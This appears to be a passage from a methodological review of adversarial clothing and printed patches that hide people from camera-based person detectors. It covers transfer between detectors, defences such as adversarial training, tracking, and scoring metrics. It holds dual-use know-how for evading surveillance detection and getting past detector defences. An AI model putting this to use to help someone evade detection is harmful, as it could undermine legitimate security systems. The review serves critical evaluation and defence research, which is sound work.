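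| Sequence-level clothing study | Shirt, trousers and hat | YOLOv3 | Wearers not given, 48 clips | From 3 m | 0.3 | 86% | YOLOv8 84%, YOLOX 81%, SSD 70%, Deformable DETR 63% |
| Yan and colleagues (TriPatch) | 24 cm patch | Not given | Wearers not given, 20 trials per condition | 0.5 to 1.5 m | Not given | Best at 1 to 1.5 m, detector not given | |
| *AdvTiles* | Shirt and trousers | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Above 90% at most angles, detector not given | |

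## Deployed cameras and defended detectors

In the tests where people wore the patches, the unseen detectors were all publicly downloadable models. A street camera runs whatever detector its manufacturer installed, and the manufacturer may have trained it to resist adversarial patterns. Other software then acts on the detector's bounding boxes.

### A shirt for Kottbusser Tor

In 2026, Berlin's police began using cameras with object recognition at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. In *Digital Camouflage*, the artist Simon Weckert (2026) describes the system as software that sorts people's behaviour into normal and suspicious. He responded with a patterned shirt, training the pattern with the public code for AdvTexture, the repeating pattern by Hu and colleagues. In his tests, YOLO models stopped detecting the wearer.

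Weckert adds that the result depends on the model, distance, angle and light. He makes no claim about any government system because outsiders can't test one, and he says even the manufacturer of Berlin's system is secret. He also writes that the shirt is not a tool for evading the police.

*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a box labelled "person" disappeared whenever Koebler, a journalist, held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. Holding up a shirt is closer to a poster test than to wearing it, and Koebler does not mention trying an ordinary shirt as a control. A street scene on Weckert's page is a better comparison because the detector marks passers-by in ordinary clothes but not the wearer, although it is a single scene chosen by the artist.

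Both demonstrations used detectors from the family the pattern was made for. Weckert does not specify which YOLO version he optimised the pattern against or which he tested it on, so the demonstrations may not be evidence of transfer even within that family. Transfer was already a weakness of AdvTexture.

Weckert told Koebler that he plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, like a fashion collection. This makes sense if the wearer knows which version a camera runs. Otherwise the wearer can't tell which pattern to choose, and the newest could be wrong for a camera that still runs an old model.

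Some descriptions of the shirt leave out these limits. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* says that AI video systems cannot detect it, and Ars Electronica's festival page *Digital Camouflage* promises invisibility to AI. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticised similar overstatement by researchers. For example, Thys and colleagues had suggested, based on their printed patches, that security systems with similar detectors might be vulnerable. Wu and colleagues described their tests more carefully, but their public claims went further than their evidence. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* warns that people may rely on such claims when detection puts them in danger.

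The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that nobody should trust clothing sold as protection from face recognition without serious testing. He adds that a software update could defeat even a garment that had passed. An update to a person detector could also defeat an adversarial patch without targeting it, because any new model is a detector the patch was not optimised on.

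### Tests on commercial products

Few claims about commercial cameras come with measurements. In an informal test for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human. She walked past it without protection, then in each of several sellers' products. The camera sent no alert for any garment from two of the sellers. It did send one when she wore infrared-reflecting glasses designed to defeat face recognition, so the alerts were still working.

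The reporter did not need the camera's weights, which makes this test closer to a real encounter than most laboratory tests. But the review does not give the number of walks, the distance or the light. A missing alert also does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the person, because the camera may apply further rules before it notifies anyone. The reporter did not test a control garment with an ordinary busy pattern.

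The same garments did not fool a second program, which recognised human poses. This could matter in Berlin, where the software has to distinguish lying down or fighting from ordinary movement. A pattern that removes YOLO's person boxes may not affect that software if it estimates poses directly from the image. But if it looks for poses only inside boxes from a person detector, it would also miss any wearer the detector missed.

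Another project, noRecognition, has raised more than $130,000 for its patterned clothing, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Its founder, the security researcher Bill Swearingen, and the car channel Donut Media covered a Toyota with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a surveillance company. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective". This is a seller's claim without a success rate, and because the test used a car, it is not evidence about people in patterned clothes.

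*DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the hobby radio blog hamradio.my, gives a more informative figure, though second-hand. It reports that the project tested its patterns on a person detector extracted from the firmware of a commercial camera. In digital simulations, the detector missed people wearing a pattern that covered the whole garment in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%), compared with 90% for a public version of YOLOv5. The people in those tests had not appeared in the optimisation. The blog describes a plain black garment as the control but gives no score for it on the camera's detector, so it is unknown how much of the 61.7% was due to the pattern.

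It is also unclear whether the 61.7% measures transfer. The blog presents access to the camera's exact weights as a way to avoid using a stand-in model. If the project optimised its pattern on those weights, the result is white-box. Either way, the camera's detector is no longer unseen to an attacker who can extract its weights from the firmware.

Live tests of face recognition are only partly relevant, because face recognition identifies a person rather than finding one. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested designers' disguises in real-life conditions. They conclude that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of a live system. That warning applies to person detectors too, though the success rates do not carry over. Companies with products to defend also disagree about whether such disguises work. Biometric Update's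 *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported in 2023 that the fashion company Cap_able claimed its clothes hid wearers from face recognition, while the vendor NtechLab insisted that its system still worked.

### After the detector

Researchers usually score a pattern frame by frame, but a surveillance system combines evidence over time. A common design runs the detector on every frame, and a tracker links each box to nearby boxes from earlier frames. Trackers can usually tolerate some missed detections. For example, a tracker might start following a person after three detections in a row and drop the track only after 30 consecutive misses. Once tracking has started, detecting the wearer in every 30th frame is enough to maintain the track, even though the pattern hides the wearer in almost 97% of frames.

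The outfit in the sequence-level clothing study evaded YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames and throughout 19 of 48 clips. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of evading detection for a whole 180-frame clip would be about one in 400 billion. The misses must therefore cluster in certain clips, perhaps because of the viewing direction. If all the clips were equally long, the detector found the wearer in an average of about 41 frames per clip in the other 29. That could be enough for a tracker to follow the wearer, if enough of those frames were consecutive.

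An attack on a tracker may also aim to confuse identities instead of hiding someone. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe PapMOT, a printable patch from 2024 that disrupts the links between a person's boxes in successive frames. The tracker may then give one person's identity to somebody else, or continue a track that no longer follows anyone. A frame-by-frame success rate would not measure this, since the detector may still draw a box around every person.

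A network of cameras gives the operator several chances to detect the wearer. Suppose each of three cameras has a 40% chance of missing the wearer for the whole time the wearer is in view. The wearer would evade all three about 6% of the time if the misses were independent, and 40% of the time if the cameras always failed together. Cameras that run the same detector will probably share some failures, but they are likely to view the wearer from different angles. The tests that Dela Cruz and colleagues discuss mainly vary the device and distance, and don't follow one person from camera to camera across a network.

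Thermal cameras, which many operators use at night, record heat instead of colour. Printed ink may barely change a shirt's temperature, so a patch that works on an ordinary camera is little evidence that it will work on a thermal one. Researchers have tested small bulbs, warm or cold blocks and infrared patches against thermal detectors. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a black T-shirt with heating elements and colour-changing dyes that reveal a hidden pattern when the wearer turns on the heat. The shirt is meant to work on visible-light and infrared cameras at the same time. Testers could also use a shirt like this as its own control by comparing results for the same person with the pattern on and off.

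In their April 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues divide evaluation into five stages: digital tests, short-range laboratory tests, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. They found tests at every stage, but few papers that covered all five. The stages include neither custom training data nor human review. Studies of mismatched training data in image classifiers suggest that custom training can make even a familiar architecture behave like a new detector.

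Human review removes much of the benefit of evading a detector, because the pattern doesn't stop the camera from recording. An unusual shirt may even make its wearer easier to find later. Police in the United States have used the Flock network at least hundreds of times to search for people by description, such as a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", according to data that 404 Media reviewed (Schneier, 2026, *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*). If such a search covers only people the software has already detected, the pattern might keep its wearer out of the results, but one detection could be enough to include them.

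### How defences work

A manufacturer can also make the detector harder to fool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine defences. Five clean the image before the detector processes it, by smoothing or removing regions that have sharp edges, unusually dense detail or the appearance of a patch. Two limit the unusually strong signals that patches tend to produce inside the network. Another adds a specially trained frame to the image.

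The ninth is adversarial training, which changes the detector's weights. During training, an algorithm alters each photograph in the way that most increases the detector's error, and the detector then learns to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the developer looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

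where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct boxes and labels, $\delta$ the alteration and $\ell$ the detector's error. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 4/255 for the model that Zhang and colleagues tested, so no colour value could change by more than 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The model therefore learned to resist faint changes across the whole image, not conspicuous patterns on clothes.

Whether a defence works can depend on the size of the patch. Zhang and colleagues first tested feature norm clipping (FNC), one of the two defences that limit strong signals, with ordinary square patches. At the usual patch size, FNC raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 37.30 to above 53. They then enlarged the patch to 1.5 times its original width (2.25 times its area) and optimised it on the defended model, and FNC no longer made a significant difference. However, the defended model's AP was still above 60 against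 a patch optimised on the undefended model, so the failure also depended on the attacker's access to the defended model.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

For the worn test, Zhang and colleagues made several sets of shirts and trousers. They optimised one on the undefended Faster R-CNN, one on the adversarially trained version, and one on those two models and the one with FNC together. Two people wore each set and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The published rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per set. The attack succeeded in a frame if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 had an IoU above 0.5 with the wearer.

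The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Bold marks the models used to optimise that set of clothes.

| Faster R-CNN with | Clothes from undefended model | Clothes from adversarially trained model | Clothes from three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | **96.09** | 67.97 | **96.09** |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | **76.56** | **64.84** |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | **98.44** |
| LGS (smooths sharp edges) | 28.12 | 78.91 | 82.81 |
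| IDBD (filters dense detail) | 25.00 | 50.78 | 69.53 |
| SAC (finds and removes patches) | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |
| APE (limits strong signals) | 92.19 | 65.62 | 94.53 |
| UDF (adds a frame) | 72.66 | 71.09 | 81.25 |
| Jedi (fills in dense detail) | 78.91 | 83.59 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard (detects patches) | 96.09 | 67.97 | 96.09 |

The clothes from three models succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence. The attacker had access to only two of the nine defended models during the optimisation, and success against the other seven ranged from 69.53% to 96.09%.

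This is strong evidence that the clothes transfer to new defences, but weaker evidence that they transfer to new detectors. All ten systems use Faster R-CNN, and the defences that clean the image can pass it to a detector the attacker already knows. SAC and NAPGuard have the same scores as the undefended model for every set of clothes, so they probably changed few or none of the outcomes.

Adversarial training was much harder to overcome for an attacker without the defended model's weights. Clothes optimised on the undefended model succeeded in 96.09% of frames on that model but in only 5.47% on the adversarially trained one. Clothes optimised on the FNC model succeeded in only 7.81% of frames on the adversarially trained model. Success rose to 64.84% only when the optimisation included the adversarially trained model, and to 76.56% when it used that model alone.

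The claim in the study's title that the clothes "break" the defences therefore holds for an attacker who has the defended model's weights. Against a passer-by without them, adversarial training worked very well in the same experiment, at least for attacks transferred between these versions of Faster R-CNN. There is no corresponding test with worn clothes on a defended YOLO model.

The adversarially trained model was also a useful stand-in for other defences. Across the seven defences not used in the three-model optimisation, clothes optimised on this model and clothes optimised on the undefended model both had an average success rate of about 70%. But the rates ranged from 51% to 84% for clothes optimised on the adversarially trained model, compared with 25% to 96% for the others. A wearer facing one unknown defence might prefer the clothes with the narrower range, because their worst result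 is better.

Digital tests poorly predicted which defences would protect the detector from real clothes. LGS failed almost completely in the digital test of the clothes from the undefended model, with an AP of 0.87, yet the worn clothes succeeded against it in only 28% of frames. Jedi had the highest AP of any defence in the digital test of the three-model pattern, but the worn version succeeded against it in 87.5% of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's good digital result to unrealistic rendering.

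From straight ahead, the three-model clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, but most defences did better from the side. In tests at several distances, the success rate averaged over all angles stayed above 20% against every defence. Zhang and colleagues do not report tests of people wearing ordinary clothes, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern contributed to the lower success rates.

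NoRecognition keeps its strongest designs off the internet so that operators can't train detectors on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. Secrecy may help against a detector trained to spot particular patterns. It would help less against the kind of adversarial training Zhang and colleagues tested, because their model learned from faint alterations to photographs and still detected people in clothes designed without access to its weights.

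Weckert lists Zhang and colleagues' study among the research behind his shirt, but he describes training the pattern with the AdvTexture code and does not mention defended models. If a camera ran an adversarially trained detector, the 5% success rate would be a better estimate of the shirt's chance of evading detection than the 65%, though neither figure was measured on a YOLO model.

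## What a realistic test has to control and report

The success rate for the same footage depends on what counts as a success. This definition could also change the transfer gap, because one detector may miss the wearer completely while another still draws a box around half of the body.

### When a partial box counts as a miss

Cao and colleagues argue that both AP and ASR overstate what patches achieve, because both can treat a fragmented or undersized box as a miss. Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector returns a box covering only the top 90 pixels. The IoU is 9,000 / 20,000 = 0.45, just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so both measures count the person as missed even though the detector has found them.

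Their replacement is the practical attack success rate (PASR), which treats a person as hidden only if no box touches them at all. Let $b_i$ be the true box of person $i$, and $D$ the set of boxes that the detector returns:

$$A(b_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{IoU}(b_i,d)=0 \text{ for every } d\in D\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An image is a success if at least one person in it is hidden. PASR is the share of successes among the $T$ images in which the detector found someone before the patch was there:

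$$\text{PASR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{i \in x_t} A(b_i)$$

The table shows how much the choice of score matters for a T-SEA patch optimised on YOLOv2. Each figure is the number of points by which the patch beat a random one, based on Cao and colleagues' averages over eight datasets.

| Score | Effect on YOLOv2 (known) | Effect on Faster R-CNN (unseen) | Gap | Share of the effect that transfers |
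|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 61.03 | 29.11 | 31.92 | 48% |
| ASR | 56.13 | 15.37 | 40.76 | 27% |
| PASR | 50.76 | 2.96 | 47.80 | 6% |

Someone who saw only the AP scores would conclude that about half of the effect transfers. By PASR, almost none of it does.

PASR is also distorted because it counts images rather than people, so it rises with the number of people in each image. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, PASR is 5% for photographs of one person and 23% for photographs of five. This may be one reason even random patches had a PASR of 16% to 23%. PASR can also understate an attack, because the attack counts as a failure if a box around a bystander slightly overlaps the wearer's arm.

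Cao and colleagues defend counting images on the grounds that a car only has to miss one pedestrian to cause a death. A surveillance test is usually meant to measure whether one particular wearer goes undetected, so it makes more sense there to average $A(b_i)$ over the wearers and ignore boxes that clearly belong to somebody else.

### Thresholds and correct answers

ASR and PASR both depend on the confidence threshold, and using one threshold for every detector can create a gap in attack success between them. Suppose the known detector normally gives people a confidence of 0.95, an unseen one gives them 0.70, and a patch lowers both scores by 0.30. At a threshold of 0.50, the known detector detects everyone and the unseen one detects nobody. At 0.30, both detect everyone and the gap is zero.

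It is fairer to set each detector's threshold by the same rule, using images without an attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* does this with a separate set of validation images. Thys and colleagues set their threshold at 0.4, where a diagonal line crosses the precision-recall curve for unpatched photographs. But they used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers, which made the curve perfect, so the threshold could not reflect the detector's real errors.

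Huang and colleagues and Bagley and colleagues do the same, which is why AP starts at 100 in their tests. This saves labelling, but it leaves out everyone the detector had already missed. Here is an invented example with 100 people:

| | Known detector | Unseen detector |
|---|---|---|
| People found without a patch | 95 | 60 |
| People found with a patch | 19 | 48 |
| ASR, using the detector's own boxes | 80% | 20% |
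| Share of all 100 people missed with a patch | 81% | 52% |

The gap is 60 points when measured against the detectors' own boxes and 29 points when measured by the share of people missed, and both figures are correct. The patch hides only 12 people from the unseen detector, but someone wearing it still has about an even chance of going undetected, mostly because the detector is poor. A paper that reports only the 20% omits that chance, which is what an operator would most want to know.

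Bayer and colleagues avoid the problem by using the labels supplied with each dataset. INRIA and COCO already have these labels, so only new footage needs labelling.

### Why 24.97 and 5.66 can describe the same attack

Bagley and colleagues report that Thys and colleagues' attack lowers YOLOv2's AP to 24.97, whereas Huang and colleagues report 5.66. Both groups used the INRIA photographs and the detector's own boxes, so neither choice explains the difference.

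The controls explain much of the difference between the two tests, as they did with Hu and colleagues' scores. Random noise lowered AP to 92.23 in Bagley and colleagues' test and to 70.67 in Huang and colleagues'. Compared with noise, the attack lowered AP by 67.26 points in the first test and 65.01 in the second, so the 19-point difference between them shrinks to 2. Subtraction is only a rough correction because AP can't fall below zero. The attack left 27% of the AP measured with noise in Bagley and colleagues' test, but only 8% in Huang and colleagues'.

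The two studies probably also used different patches. Huang and colleagues reran the older method on each of their eight detectors. Bagley and colleagues describe their patch as the one from the 2019 paper and write that they generated a second version, without the printability term, themselves. If they took the first patch from the published files, their two patches came from different optimisation runs, which could explain why removing the printability restriction seemed to weaken the attack.

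Test procedures also differ. Thys and colleagues randomly varied the patch's angle, size and lighting during the test, as they had during optimisation, which makes the test harder than if the patch lay flat on the chest. Bayer and colleagues fixed the position and made each patch three quarters as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so a patch covers 22.5% of a 100 × 250 pixel box. Publishing such a rule lets other groups reproduce the coverage.

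Testing a patch on different photographs can remove nearly all of its effect. Cao and colleagues took a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method and tested it on COCO and seven sets of driving footage, where people look much smaller. AP on YOLOv2, the detector the patch was optimised on, was 76.33 with the patch and 81.74 with a random one. The AP of 5.66 therefore applies to one combination of patch, detector, photographs and coverage, and isn't a general measure of the attack.

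Research on image classifiers has the same difficulty. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks. The lack of one may have biased earlier comparisons. Researchers usually address this by rerunning older attacks in the new test, as Cao and colleagues did with 13 of them. This takes a lot of computation, and the comparison is fair only if the researchers tune the older attacks as carefully as their own.

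### When an unseen detector is not independent

A detector that played no part in the optimisation may still have an architecture very similar to that of the known detector. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, the known detector is a medium-sized YOLOv5, and the unseen ones are two larger YOLOv5 models and three YOLOv11 models. The study calls the result "strong cross-architecture transferability", but it provides no evidence about detectors outside the YOLO family. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tested attacks built on each of seven detectors against the other six, and the attacks transferred mainly between detectors of the same architecture family.

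Detectors from different families may still share training data. All 28 of Bayer and colleagues' detectors use official weights trained on COCO, so RT-DETR and the YOLO models learned what people look like from the same photographs. The deepfake study measured how much such connections help an attacker, by comparing pairs of models that differed in one respect at a time:

| What the two models share | Rise in success rate, AutoAttack | Rise in success rate, CW-EOT |
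|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22 points | 13 points |
| Pretraining | 9 points | 21 points |
| Training data | 3 points | 19 points |

The CW-EOT column is more relevant because that attack, like most patch attacks, uses expectation over transformation. Both attacks make faint changes to whole images, so the numbers do not apply to patches, but they do suggest that a new architecture trained on COCO is an easier test than it looks.

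A detector is also no longer unseen once its results influence the method. Cao and colleagues chose how often to pad their training photographs based on how well the patches transferred, and Huang and colleagues illustrate their choice of patch size with AP on the test photographs. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, each leaving a detector with an AP of 40, but chance moves each measurement by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 34 on average, and the apparent gain of 6 points will vanish on a new detector.

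### Five relatives and one stranger

An average over unseen detectors gives the most weight to the detector family with the most models in the test. For example, Cao and colleagues' PASR results (in per cent) for the T-SEA patch optimised on YOLOv2 include five other YOLO models and Faster R-CNN.

| Tested on | Random patch | T-SEA patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 16.99 | 36.16 | 19.17 |
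| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.81 | 50.95 | 30.14 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.22 | 23.16 | 4.94 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.09 | 44.11 | 21.02 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.14 | 31.67 | 9.53 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.07 | 26.03 | 2.96 |
| Average | 20.72 | 35.35 | 14.63 |

The patch beats the control by only 3 points on Faster R-CNN, although its average lead of almost 15 points across detectors looks like moderate transfer. Giving each detector family equal weight lowers the average to 10 points, still more than three times the effect on Faster R-CNN.

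A detector's family does not perfectly predict how well a patch will transfer to it, though. The patch did almost as badly on YOLOv4, which is related to the detector it was optimised on, as on Faster R-CNN, yet it beat the control by 17 points on SSD, which is not a YOLO model. An average would not show this however it was weighted, so a paper needs to report the result for every detector.

### A test design and its costs

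These faults suggest seven steps. Several published studies already take some of them.

| Step | Main cost | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| State what the attacker knows | A narrower claim | Cao and colleagues allow one known detector and one low-resolution dataset |
| Fix the patch before testing | Separate detectors and photographs for choosing settings | Bayer and colleagues use one procedure and test every patch it produces |
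| Hold out whole families and training sets | Training new detectors | The deepfake study excludes attacks from models with the target's backbone or full training set |
| Report every cell, with control patches | More detector runs, but no new patches | Bagley and colleagues give a random-patch score for all eight detectors |
| Repeat with different random seeds | Ten seeds need ten times the optimisation | Bayer and colleagues make ten patches per detector |
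| Test transfer physically | Printing, filming and labelling | The sequence-level clothing study films one outfit and tests five detectors |
| Publish failures | A weaker headline result | The deepfake study releases the results for every pair of models |

To fix a patch in advance, a group has to write down the detectors, photographs, thresholds and definition of success before it sees any results. It also has to split the unseen detectors between choosing settings and final testing. With eight detectors, for example, it could optimise on one, use three to choose settings and keep four for a single final test. The final result then rests on fewer detectors, but the group could not have tuned the patch to them.

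Holding out training data takes the most work. A strong test would optimise the patch on YOLOv2, choose settings on other YOLO models, and finish by testing it on Faster R-CNN, DETR and a detector trained on the research group's own footage. That last detector needs thousands of labelled training images, but it is the best stand-in for a manufacturer's private model.

Testing every patch on every detector takes less work than it appears to. Bayer and colleagues' 280 patches and 28 detectors require 7,840 test runs per dataset, but a computer can do these unattended, and a grey control patch adds only 28. A group with a small budget should start with this kind of test.

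Two runs of the same method with different seeds can produce patches of different strength. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points of AP, the difference between two methods with one patch each has a standard error of 5.7 points, about the same as the 6-point difference between Bagley and colleagues' two superpixel patches on YOLOv2. With ten patches per method, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. Bagley and colleagues used a single fixed seed, which makes their work repeatable but doesn't measure how much their results depend on the seed. Detectors can also vary between training runs. The deepfake study trained each model only once and reports that it could not measure this variation.

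A physical test needs a control and repeatable conditions. When Bagley and colleagues filmed real people as well as cardboard figures, the poses matched only roughly, so the researchers warn against comparing the scores of corresponding frames. Better simulation can bring tests that paste patches into images closer to filmed tests. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) argue in *REAP* that digital tests may mislead if they ignore pose, location and light, and they built a road-sign benchmark that accounts for all three.

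Dela Cruz and colleagues ask surveillance studies to report how long an effect lasts, how it varies with camera and distance, whether it works on both visible and thermal cameras, and how realistic the patterned object is. Cao and colleagues offer a simple way to measure duration. They fixed a printed patch to a pedestrian's chest, drove towards the person at about 7 km/h, and recorded the most consecutive frames without a detection. They used a blank sheet as the control. The longest run was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) with their own patch and between 5 and 12 frames with three earlier ones. Cao and colleagues name YOLOv4-tiny as the detector that missed the pedestrian but don't specify which detector they optimised the printed patch on, so the result can't count as evidence of transfer.

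Reporting failures takes little extra computation, but it may make a paper less appealing to reviewers. Even a short table of the physical transfer results that Bagley and colleagues left out would have let other groups judge how poor they were. Releasing the detector's boxes and confidences for every frame would be better, because readers could apply their own threshold or calculate PASR.

### White-box tests as a worst case

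A defender wants to know the greatest harm any patch could do to one detector $f$:

$$V(f)=\max_{p} E(f,p)$$

Nobody can test every patch, so each experiment gives only a lower bound on $V(f)$. White-box optimisation usually gives the highest bound because it uses the detector's gradients. A defender who tested only transferred patches could badly underestimate the danger if the model is public or leaked.

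A white-box result is still only an estimate of the worst case. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the T-SEA patch optimised on YOLOv5 left that detector with an AP of 64.10. Six of the seven T-SEA patches optimised on other detectors lowered its AP further, two of them by less than a point. The patch optimised on Faster R-CNN lowered it to 57.74. A defender should therefore test both white-box and transferred patches and use the strongest result as the estimate.

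A patch's failure to transfer is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because a better patch may still transfer. Huang and colleagues optimised two patches on YOLOv2, one by Thys and colleagues' method and one by their own, T-SEA, and tested both on YOLOv4. YOLOv4's average precision (AP) was 48.49 with the first patch and 5.68 with the T-SEA patch, although the detector and the attacker's access to it were the same in both tests.

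The deepfake study found an equally large difference by changing the source model. On average, an attack built on one model succeeded against another 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. Even without sources that shared the target's backbone or full training set, 64% of images were vulnerable to at least one attack from an eligible source.

That 64% is an upper bound for this collection of attacks, because it assumes the attacker can pick the best one for each image after seeing the results. A person in a printed shirt can't change the pattern from frame to frame. If each of three shirts hides the wearer in a different 20% of frames, picking the best shirt for every frame gives a success rate of 60%, but wearing any one of them gives 20%. A test of clothing should instead choose the strongest single pattern on one set of footage and measure its success on another.
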